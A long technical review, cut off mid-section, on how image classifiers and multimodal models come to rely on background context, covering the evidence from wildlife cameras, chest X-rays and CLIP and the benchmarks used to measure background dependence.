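# Invariance to background context in image classifiers: how it is tested, and whether it is the right requirement

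## What does it mean for an image classifier to be invariant to context?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Today nearly all image classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. The label usually names one object, which usually fills only part of the picture, and everything else is its context, or background. Roughly, a classifier is invariant to context if the background makes no difference to how it treats the object. Researchers define this precisely in more than one way, and they disagree about which backgrounds should make no difference.

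The standard example is a cow photographed away from pasture. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested three photographs of cows on ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its five most confident labels were terms like "water" and "beach". Neither list included "cow", though one included "mammal". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) built a thought experiment on this. If most training pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, a network can do very well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it will fail on an easy picture of a cow on sand. Larger and newer models have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which collected 124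 misleading correlations of this general sort to test large vision-language models, has a category for background cues. Its example is a model that judges a person to be wet because the person is near a lake.

### How ordinary training lets the background in

Training starts from a loss function ℓ, a number that grows as the prediction f(x) for a picture x gets further from the correct label y. Developers then adjust the network to make the average loss over their n training pictures as small as they can:

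minimise over f: (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average is taken over collected data. The formula doesn't specify which pixels the network should use, so any that lower the loss are equally acceptable, whether they show grass or horns.

ERM often produces a classifier that relies on the background, even though the shape of a cow is better evidence of a cow than a field is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives several reasons for this. The background can be easier to learn. It can also be a less noisy signal, since a camel may be distant or half hidden while the sand fills the frame. And a large network can memorise the few training pictures that break the usual pairing of animal and background, and so lower the training loss without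 learning the shape.

The usual check on a trained network does not catch this. Developers shuffle their data, set a random part aside as a test set, and measure accuracy on it. Training and test pictures are then independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed). If 85% of the cows stand on grass and 85% of the camels on sand, a rule that uses only the landscape will score about 85% on both sets, because shuffling has given them the same mix of landscapes. The test score is a valid estimate of accuracy on more pictures of the same kind, but it does not show which parts of the picture the network relied on.

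*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test set with the original layout could show which one the network had learned.

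In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks had equivalent accuracy on i.i.d. data but behaved differently when tested under other conditions, so the i.i.d. test score may not even be enough to tell which rule a given training run has produced. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and they distinguish it from cases where the background adds information that the object's own pixels lack. In those cases, the most accurate predictor on i.i.d. data has to use the background, and forbidding it lowers accuracy. When the problem is underspecification, a network that ignores the background can be just as accurate, and the developer only has to find it. Much of the argument over invariance depends on which of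 these situations applies to a given task.

Reliance on the background shows up when the data change. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that supplied the training data and the one the model meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of such shifts, treat all the data as a mixture of domains d, each with its own distribution P_d:

P_train = Σ_d q_d^train · P_d and P_test = Σ_d q_d^test · P_d

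The weights q are the proportions of the data that come from each domain. A shift can bring in domains that had zero weight in training, such as a new country, a new wildlife camera or a new hospital. It can also keep the old domains and change their proportions, as when cows on beaches go from rare to common.

Work on invariance usually calls a domain an "environment", meaning a set of data collected under one set of conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. Pooling the two in equal parts gives the 85% above. Keeping them separate shows that the link between cows and grass is strong but varies, and shuffling them together destroys that evidence. Their real example is MNIST, the well-known set of handwritten digits. Its makers carefully mixed the writers across the training and test sets,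 and so discarded the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

### What makes a background "spurious"

Researchers call the link between cows and grass "spurious", but they use the word in different senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine learning papers to find out what the word meant in each. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but only 12 of the papers (4%) used that definition. Far more called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers) or because it is irrelevant to the task (104). Papers also cited harm (80) and the fact that a human would not use the correlation (53). Many gave more than one of these reasons.

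Spuriousness is easiest to define causally. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) defines a factor as spurious if it affects the input and is statistically associated with the label but does not cause the label. A non-causal correlation can still be reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well for as long as the moon affected both.

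Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when it is unstable, meaning that one does not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. Invariant learning mostly needs this sense of the word, because it can be checked directly with data from several environments. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which environments are considered. A correlation may hold in a different city but not on a different continent. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so every correlation is spurious unless the range of distributions is restricted, and that authors rarely say which distributions they have in mind.

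Context can also be irrelevant in the sense that a human judges it so, which covers both the relevance and the human-likeness that Bell and Wang found. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) used human annotators to make this judgment. It counts a visual attribute as "core" if it is always part of the definition of the object, as limbs are for a dog, and as spurious if it only tends to appear alongside the object, as flowers or a vase might. This distinction can be unclear in real pictures. Bell and Wang reproduce a photograph of a person holding up a fish from ImageNet, a large standard dataset, where it is labeled "tench", a kind of fish. The person counts as background only because the dataset has no label for "angler" or "person". With a different list of labels, the person could have been the object.

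Formal definitions run into the same difficulty. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect in the data, so the strength of a correlation can't determine whether it is spurious. This objection seems right, since classifiers rely on grass to identify cows because grass predicts cows very well.

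Relying on a correlation can be harmful even when the correlation is stable. Most nurses today are women, for example, but Bell and Wang point out that people can reasonably object to an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman.

The pasture behind a cow can be judged in each of these senses. It is causally spurious, because a cow moved to a beach is still a cow. Whether it is unstable depends on where the classifier will be used. A model that finds cattle on alpine farms every summer may lose nothing by using the grass, which will be there next year too, but the correlation breaks if the same model is used on photographs of cattle on beaches. Relevance depends on the question being asked. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a developer who wants to sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds by their own features, and who should therefore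 treat the water behind them as spurious. A developer who wants to sort the same birds by habitat needs the water and should treat the birds' features as spurious. Harm depends on the use as well, since missing a cow in a photo album does little harm, but missing one on a road could kill someone.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, accept that each analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. A claim that some background is spurious is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and where the classifier will be used. Most formal work assumes an answer at the outset. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for instance, assumes that the foreground of a picture causes its label and that the background causes only a separate attribute.

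### Three requirements under one name

An analyst who has decided that the label should depend on the animal and not the landscape must still decide what invariance requires of the classifier. Wang and Veitch list five formal notions of invariance among training methods alone, and note that these often contradict one another. A survey by Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), *Context-Adaptive Inference*, groups methods with quite different objectives under the single heading of "context-invariant training". For backgrounds, three separate requirements matter most.

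**Output invariance** concerns single pictures. Treat a picture as an object o on a background b, and write f(o, b) for the classifier's prediction. The requirement is that

f(o, b) = f(o, b′) for every object o and all backgrounds b and b′

An image classifier is invariant to background context if its prediction stays the same when only the background changes, for example when a cow is cut out and pasted onto sand, snow or a car park. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, test this with one object and a series of backgrounds b₁ to bₙ. D'Amour and colleagues call any check that compares altered versions of one input a contrastive evaluation. Veitch and colleagues give the general requirement as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input one would have observed had the irrelevant factor taken the value z. A pasted picture differs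 slightly from X(z), since a real cow on a real beach would also have sand on its hooves and different light on its back. Invariance does not require the prediction to be correct, so a classifier that answers "cow" to every image is invariant.

**Predictive invariance** concerns the relation between what the network extracts from pictures and the true labels. Think of the network as a representation Φ, which turns a picture X into a list of numbers, followed by a simple classifier that reads those numbers. The requirement is that

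E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for every value h that the environments share

Here Y is the label. With cows coded as 1 and camels as 0, the expectation is the probability that a picture with features h shows a cow. In the example of the two countries, we now also assume that each country has as many camels as cows, and that its camels stand on sand as often as its cows stand on grass. If Φ records only the colour of the landscape, the probability of a cow given "green" is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so Φ fails the condition. Φ meets it if it records the animal's shape and shape always identifies the animal, because the probability of a cow given a cow's shape is then 1 in both countries. Arjovsky and colleagues state the condition as a requirement that one classifier on top of Φ be optimal in all environments at once. The two statements are equivalent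 for the common loss functions (squared error and cross-entropy).

**Group robustness** concerns error rates. A group is the set of all examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. An environment normally contains several of them. The requirement is that

max over groups g of P(f(X) ≠ Y | g) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest error rate the developer will tolerate in any group, however rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, work with the average loss in each group in place of the error rate, and train to make the largest one as small as possible. They also show why the maximum is worth reporting. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto land or water, mostly matching the bird, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird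 on land. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures and 60.0% in its worst group, an error rate of 40% that the average almost entirely conceals. To compute that figure someone has to know the background of every test picture as well as its label. Sagawa and colleagues' training method needs the same information for every training picture, although the finished network classifies new pictures without it.

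## What failures led researchers to ask for invariance?

Waterbirds consists of composite images, so a network's errors on it cannot show how much backgrounds matter in unaltered photographs. The case for invariance rests mainly on failures with ordinary images. Two studies from 2018, one of wildlife photographs and one of chest X-rays, set the pattern of training a network on images from a few places, then testing it both there and somewhere new.

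### Wildlife cameras in new places

Beery and colleagues gave the cow photographs to ClarifAI only as an illustration. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. Each camera's pictures share nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They kept to one region so that the species would be the same throughout. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures those ten took on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

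The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

The background explains only part of the gap in error rates between old and new cameras. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% for old cameras and 19.56% for new ones. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11, but the error rate for new cameras was still more than double the rate for old ones. A box leaves a little scenery around the animal, and pictures from new cameras also differ in lighting, angle and sometimes the kind of flash. In one failure, the network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon.

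Detecting animals transferred to new cameras much better than identifying their species. A detector, which only has to draw a box around any animal, scored about 77% at familiar cameras and 71% at new ones (in mean average precision, a standard measure), and the gap nearly vanished when it could use several frames from the same burst. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that the accuracy of species classifiers sometimes drops "catastrophically" in a new region, because of both new backgrounds and species missing from the training data. They therefore use one general detector everywhere but train a new classifier for each region on a small set of labelled pictures from that region, rather than relying on one classifier to transfer.

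### X-rays from new hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar failure in medicine and showed more of the mechanism. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

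The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia but only 1.2% of the NIH ones were. If one draws an X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the pooled set, the first will usually come from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so a rule based only on the hospital ranks most pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule scores 0.861 without using the image at all. The rule is useless within a single hospital, where their network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

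A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The clues are therefore not confined to the edges, and cropping would probably not remove them. A scanner's contrast and processing affect every pixel, including those that show the lungs. This is one reason to want a definition of invariance that does not depend on cutting an object out of its background.

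The second network proves only that the clue was available. To test whether pneumonia networks would use it, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, each with pneumonia in 5% of the total. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on their X-rays and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients, against 0.1% at the other source), the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, and in two of the study's five comparisons between training hospitals and new ones, the drop was not significant. But the researchers changed only where the pneumonia came from, and it is hard to explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions unless the network was using the hospital as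 a clue.

Training and using a model in a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error. Pneumonia rates also differed (41.1% on the wards, 32.8% in the emergency department), so the scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined how other groups had built networks that seemed to detect the disease on X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way, with positives largely from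 figures in scientific papers and negatives from NIH. These networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Maps of the pixels that influenced their output often highlighted the left–right markers and the image edges. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and about a million for the negative one.

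DeGrave and colleagues also found that a test at a new hospital can miss the fault. Patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from other patients in both collections they compared, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy when moved between them. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Zech and colleagues had raised a related worry about collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube may do well in every hospital but miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need a diagnosis.

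### Models trained on pictures from the web

These early networks learned from thousands to hundreds of thousands of images. CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. It classifies an image without further training by picking the best match among captions such as "a photo of a vulture". Used this way, it was more robust to shifted test sets than existing models trained on ImageNet.

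Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that those test sets overstated CLIP's robustness, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people post sightings of wildlife. They discarded unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one CLIP model on the rest. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which this model did best in an "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst in a "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

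A drop was guaranteed for the model used to choose the groups, so its average loss of 30 points means little. But every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tried also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. Models trained on ImageNet mostly lost less, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are not always more robust than ImageNet models. This comparison seems weak, since photographs picked using CLIP's mistakes are bound to disadvantage CLIP, just as the older tests disadvantaged ImageNet models.

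*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a fall in accuracy on CounterAnimal need not mean that a model relies on the background. A vulture in a tree, for example, may be harder to recognise because it is partly hidden or has its wings folded. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. For one large CLIP model, the gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without any background. They suggest that the hard photographs are harder by some 8 to 10 points regardless of background. Even the 6.5 points that disappeared may overstate the role of the background, because their procedure also enlarged the animal. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models have trouble with animals in unusual places, but the background probably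 accounts for only about half of the headline drops.

Multimodal language models, which take both images and text, have the same weakness. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic way to look for it. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks real photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The researchers take the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, ask the model in three wordings whether it sees the object, and compare the answers. They do this with photographs that contain the object, to count misses, and with photographs that do not, to count hallucinations. For each object, they report the cue that makes the most difference.

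GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. The paper's current version adds Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model released in February 2026, which gives some idea of the effect's current size. Without the cue, its recognition rate fell from 96.9% to 86.4% on COCO and from 97.0% to 83.3% on 100 ImageNet classes. It wrongly reported absent objects in 6.8% of COCO photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without, compared with 18.8% and 1.9% on ImageNet. Qwen2-VL, an older model in the same family, had a larger recognition gap on COCO but a smaller one on ImageNet, so there is no clear trend, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the gaps they measured to compare models. These results may not hold for much larger systems.

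The gaps describe the worst cue found for each object, so a typical cue has a smaller effect. The missed objects are also open to the objection that Rubinstein and colleagues raised about CounterAnimal, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see for reasons other than the unusual setting. The hallucinations are better evidence, because when there is no hydrant in the picture, the mistake can't be explained by the hydrant being hard to see.

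Telling models to ignore the background did not fix the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues told three of the models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, all three hallucinated more often on photographs with the cue, and the rate for one rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that Qwen3-VL, also told to ignore the background, reached 86.5% accuracy overall on the Waterbirds composites but 70.6% in its worst group.

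### Is more data the answer?

Researchers argued from these cases that an average score can hide the fault, as the AUC of 0.931 did. The fault then appears when someone installs the model in a new place, which is usually the point of building it. More data from the same source may not help. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped pictures from their ten cameras, and accuracy at new cameras went from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%. By a rough estimate, they needed 10,000 training pictures of a species to do as well at new cameras as they did at familiar ones with 500. If the average score can miss the problem and more data may not fix it, it makes sense to ask for invariance directly, as a separate requirement in training and testing.

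One objection is that ten cameras or two hospitals provide very little to learn from. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten locations, although going from two to ten had made no visible difference. CLIP is the best evidence for this objection. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP succeeds on shifted test sets merely because it has seen similar pictures. After the training images that most resembled the test sets were removed, models trained on the remainder still generalised far better than ImageNet models of matching performance. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, also judge that models trained on images and text over-rely on the background less than earlier classifiers did.

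Wang and colleagues ran CounterAnimal on CLIP models of several sizes, trained on several datasets. LAION-400M and LAION-2B hold roughly 400 million and 2 billion captioned pictures from the web, while DataComp-1B holds about a billion that its makers filtered strictly for quality. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error rate on the hard group divided by the error rate on the easy group.

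| Network | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
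| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Five times as much data of the same kind barely reduced the drop in accuracy. A larger network and better-filtered data helped more, and together they cut the drop by more than half. Wang and colleagues consider this direction promising and report that their conclusions hold when they adjust for overall accuracy. But the best model in the table, though it makes far fewer mistakes than the worst, still makes nearly twice as many on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. Scale has made the models better at recognising animals on all backgrounds, but by this ratio it has not reduced the relative disadvantage of unusual ones. Users who care about the total number of mistakes still benefit.

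Varied training data helps when it breaks the link between context and label, but combining sources can also create such a link. Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks could not have used the hospital as a clue if all their training data had come from one hospital. Pooling data from NIH and Mount Sinai made that clue available. The pooled network also had the best score in Indiana of the three networks trained on the full data (0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for those trained on one source), though the margins of error overlap. However, its score on test data from its training hospitals overstated its accuracy in Indiana by more than the other two networks' scores did.

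How people assemble the data therefore matters as well as how much they collect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in sharpness and contrast that would reveal the diagnosis. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had compiled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. Zech and colleagues could balance the disease rates because they knew the hospital and the diagnosis for every X-ray. Doing the same for two billion captioned pictures from the web is much harder.

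## How is dependence on the background tested by changing the background?

The easy and hard photographs in CounterAnimal showed different animals, so they differed in more than the background. Keeping the same animal and changing only the background removes most of this problem and directly tests output invariance.

The test begins with a photograph x and a mask m, which has the value 1 at every pixel of the object and 0 everywhere else. The experimenter takes a second picture b, usually a photograph with its own object removed, and combines the two pixel by pixel:

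x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · b

The experimenter compares the classifier's labels for several composites that show the same object on different backgrounds. The object looks the same in all of them, so any difference in the labels must come from the background or from the editing.

The way a picture is edited can greatly affect the result, even in the simplest version of the test. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) replaced backgrounds with plain white or with a texture. On VOC12, a collection of everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white and to 46% on textures. Neither replacement gives any information about the label, so the loss of a useful background cannot explain why accuracy was 29 points lower on textures than on white. The textures must have done some harm of their own, so a fair test has to compare one edited picture with another.

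### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the best-known test of this kind. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures in each. The researchers traced the objects with a standard program, GrabCut, then made eight versions of the dataset that differ only in what happens to the object and the background. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on all the ImageNet photographs in the nine classes, and can be compared with the 11.1% expected from guessing.

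| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3 |
| MIXED-SAME | unchanged | from a picture of the same class | 89.9 |
| ONLY-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1 |
| MIXED-RAND | unchanged | from a picture of a random class | 75.6 |
| MIXED-NEXT | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in a fixed order | 71.2 |
| NO-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8 |
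| ONLY-BG-T | covered with copies of the background | unchanged | 43.6 |
| ONLY-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0 |

The network did far better than chance with no object in the picture. It also did worse on random backgrounds than on black ones, which suggests that the wrong background can cause errors beyond those caused by removing useful information.

The main measure is the background gap:

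background gap = accuracy on MIXED-SAME − accuracy on MIXED-RAND

The background gap is the accuracy on MIXED-SAME minus the accuracy on MIXED-RAND. Pictures in both sets have rough edges around the object and sometimes a rim of the old background, so the subtraction should cancel the effect of these flaws. A ResNet-50 trained on the whole of ImageNet scored 96.2% on ORIGINAL, 82.3% on MIXED-SAME and 76.3% on MIXED-RAND. Its background gap is 6.0 points, but subtracting from the accuracy on ORIGINAL would have given 19.9.

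The gap may also understate dependence on the background. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet labels, so MIXED-SAME can put a penguin in a jungle. Some of the 13.9 points the network lost between ORIGINAL and MIXED-SAME may therefore come from a real dependence on scenery more specific than the broad class. The subtraction removes this dependence along with the effect of the editing flaws.

Networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, and those trained only on the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. ImageNet's much finer labels may account for a little of it, since telling apart 116 kinds of dog might force a network to rely on the dog rather than the background. Finer labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points in a controlled comparison, and larger training sets did not noticeably change it.

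An average over random backgrounds is a poor guide to the worst one, so the researchers also looked for backgrounds that would fool the network into returning the background's class. They found at least one for 87.5% of objects. One insect background made the network classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% figure comes closest to the strict definition of output invariance, which covers all backgrounds, but trying more backgrounds can only raise it.

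Xiao and colleagues also conclude that networks require the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. They count a picture if the network is right on the original but wrong on the MIXED-RAND composite of the same object. "Require" seems too strong, because some of these pictures were probably recognisable without their background, and the network failed on them because of the cutting and pasting or because the new scene was misleading. The network, trained on the ORIGINAL pictures, scored 86.0% on ORIGINAL, 73.8% on MIXED-SAME and 53.6% on MIXED-RAND. More than a third of the fall from ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND was therefore already present on MIXED-SAME, where the background still came from the right class.

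### Have newer models closed the gap?

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet models were better at guessing the class from the background alone but had smaller background gaps. They inferred that models may not have to lose accuracy on ordinary benchmarks to become invariant to the background. Sehwag and colleagues saw the same two trends in 32 networks. With the object whited out, accuracy rose from 0.9% for a small network to 5.9% for one of the largest, while the drop in accuracy from changing the background shrank.

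Later results are mixed. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, had a bigger gap than ordinary ImageNet networks. The paper's own model, which masks out the background before it classifies, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) added a simple nine-class classifier to three networks trained on captioned web images and tested them. Its own network scored 91.0% on MIXED-SAME and 79.8% on MIXED-RAND, a gap of 11.3 points, which is ordinary by 2020 standards.

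*LeVLJEPA* ranks the three networks by how much accuracy they lose relative to ORIGINAL. Its own network loses the least, 17.2 points on MIXED-RAND against 18.1 for SigLIP. SigLIP is marginally ahead on the background gap (11.1 points). The order therefore depends on whether one controls for the editing, as the background gap does, although the difference is too small to matter.

A network can have a gap of zero without being invariant. When the background changes, it could get some pictures wrong that it had got right, and get as many others right that it had got wrong, so its average would stay the same. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each MIXED-SAME picture with a MIXED-RAND picture that shows the same cut-out at the same size and place. It also compares the MIXED-SAME picture with a version that has no natural background, to check that the result does not depend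 on one particular replacement.

### Which backgrounds should the test use?

Liao and colleagues object to choosing backgrounds at random. Most random backgrounds are implausible, such as a living room behind a fish, and a developer mainly needs to know how well a model will work in the scenes it is likely to be used on. An overall average doesn't show this. Tests of other kinds of invariance avoid the problem because the changes have a natural order, which backgrounds lack. For example, if a model recognises cars rotated by up to 30 degrees but no further, a developer can judge whether that is enough.

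A test of a seal detector partly supports this objection. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed each of 44 seals in 15 environments. The detector missed the seal in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%), and the paper calls it largely invariant. But it missed 31.8% of the seals on beaches, 18.2% of those on rocks and 15.9% of those in winter scenes, and almost none in offices, cities or deserts. Seals live on beaches and rocks, so the average over all 15 environments greatly overstates the detector's suitability for wildlife surveys. The paper suggests that sand, rocks and snow sometimes hid the seal's features, so the misses don't necessarily show that the detector depends on context.

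Liao and colleagues propose to put backgrounds in order by how closely their contents are associated with those of the original picture. First, existing scene-recognition models list keywords for every picture, such as "sky" and "tree". The researchers then build a graph in which each keyword is a point, and a link from keyword a to keyword b has the weight

confidence(a → b) = (number of pictures with both a and b) / (number of pictures with a)

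Many pictures yield only one to three keywords, too few to find a good range of backgrounds, so the search follows links from those keywords to other terms. For example, "sky" and "tree" lead to "earth", "field road" and "water", which lead to further terms. The distance from a picture to a background depends on the shortest path between their keywords, measured by the number of links or by their combined weight. The search excludes any background that already contains the kind of object being tested.

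The researchers summarize each model's results in a "variance matrix". For every pair of composites, they take the difference between the model's highest confidence scores on the two images and plot it using the two backgrounds' distances from the original picture as coordinates. They then smooth these points into a grid. If a model's confidence is stable on plausible backgrounds but varies widely on remote ones, the matrix will have small values in the corner where both distances are short and larger values elsewhere.

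To automate how these grids are read, the researchers trained 250 networks on ImageNet-9 and tested them with a pool of 20,000 backgrounds. Three experts labelled each network "not invariant", "borderline" or "invariant". Their agreement was moderate to good (0.59 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained a random forest, a statistical classifier, on two thirds of the networks. Its predictions matched the experts' majority label for 79.7% of the remaining networks. Predictions based on worst-case accuracy alone matched for 64.4%.

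The 79.7% measures agreement with experts who had looked at the same grids, so it does not show that the verdicts predict failures in use. One grid records the model's confidence in its top answer but not the answer itself, so a model that switches from "fish" to "bird" with equal confidence would look steady in that grid. A second grid, taken from an inner layer of the network, might reveal the change. The ordering of backgrounds seems more useful than the automatic verdict, because a developer can combine it with knowledge of where the model will run.

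### Does accuracy fall steadily with distance?

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ordered backgrounds on a much larger scale. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, has 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes. They tested 35 models on about 954,000 composites made from 260 of the backgrounds.

They take their measure of distance from classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of numbers uᵢ for each label i, and labels that look alike to the network tend to have similar lists. The distance between two labels is

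Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

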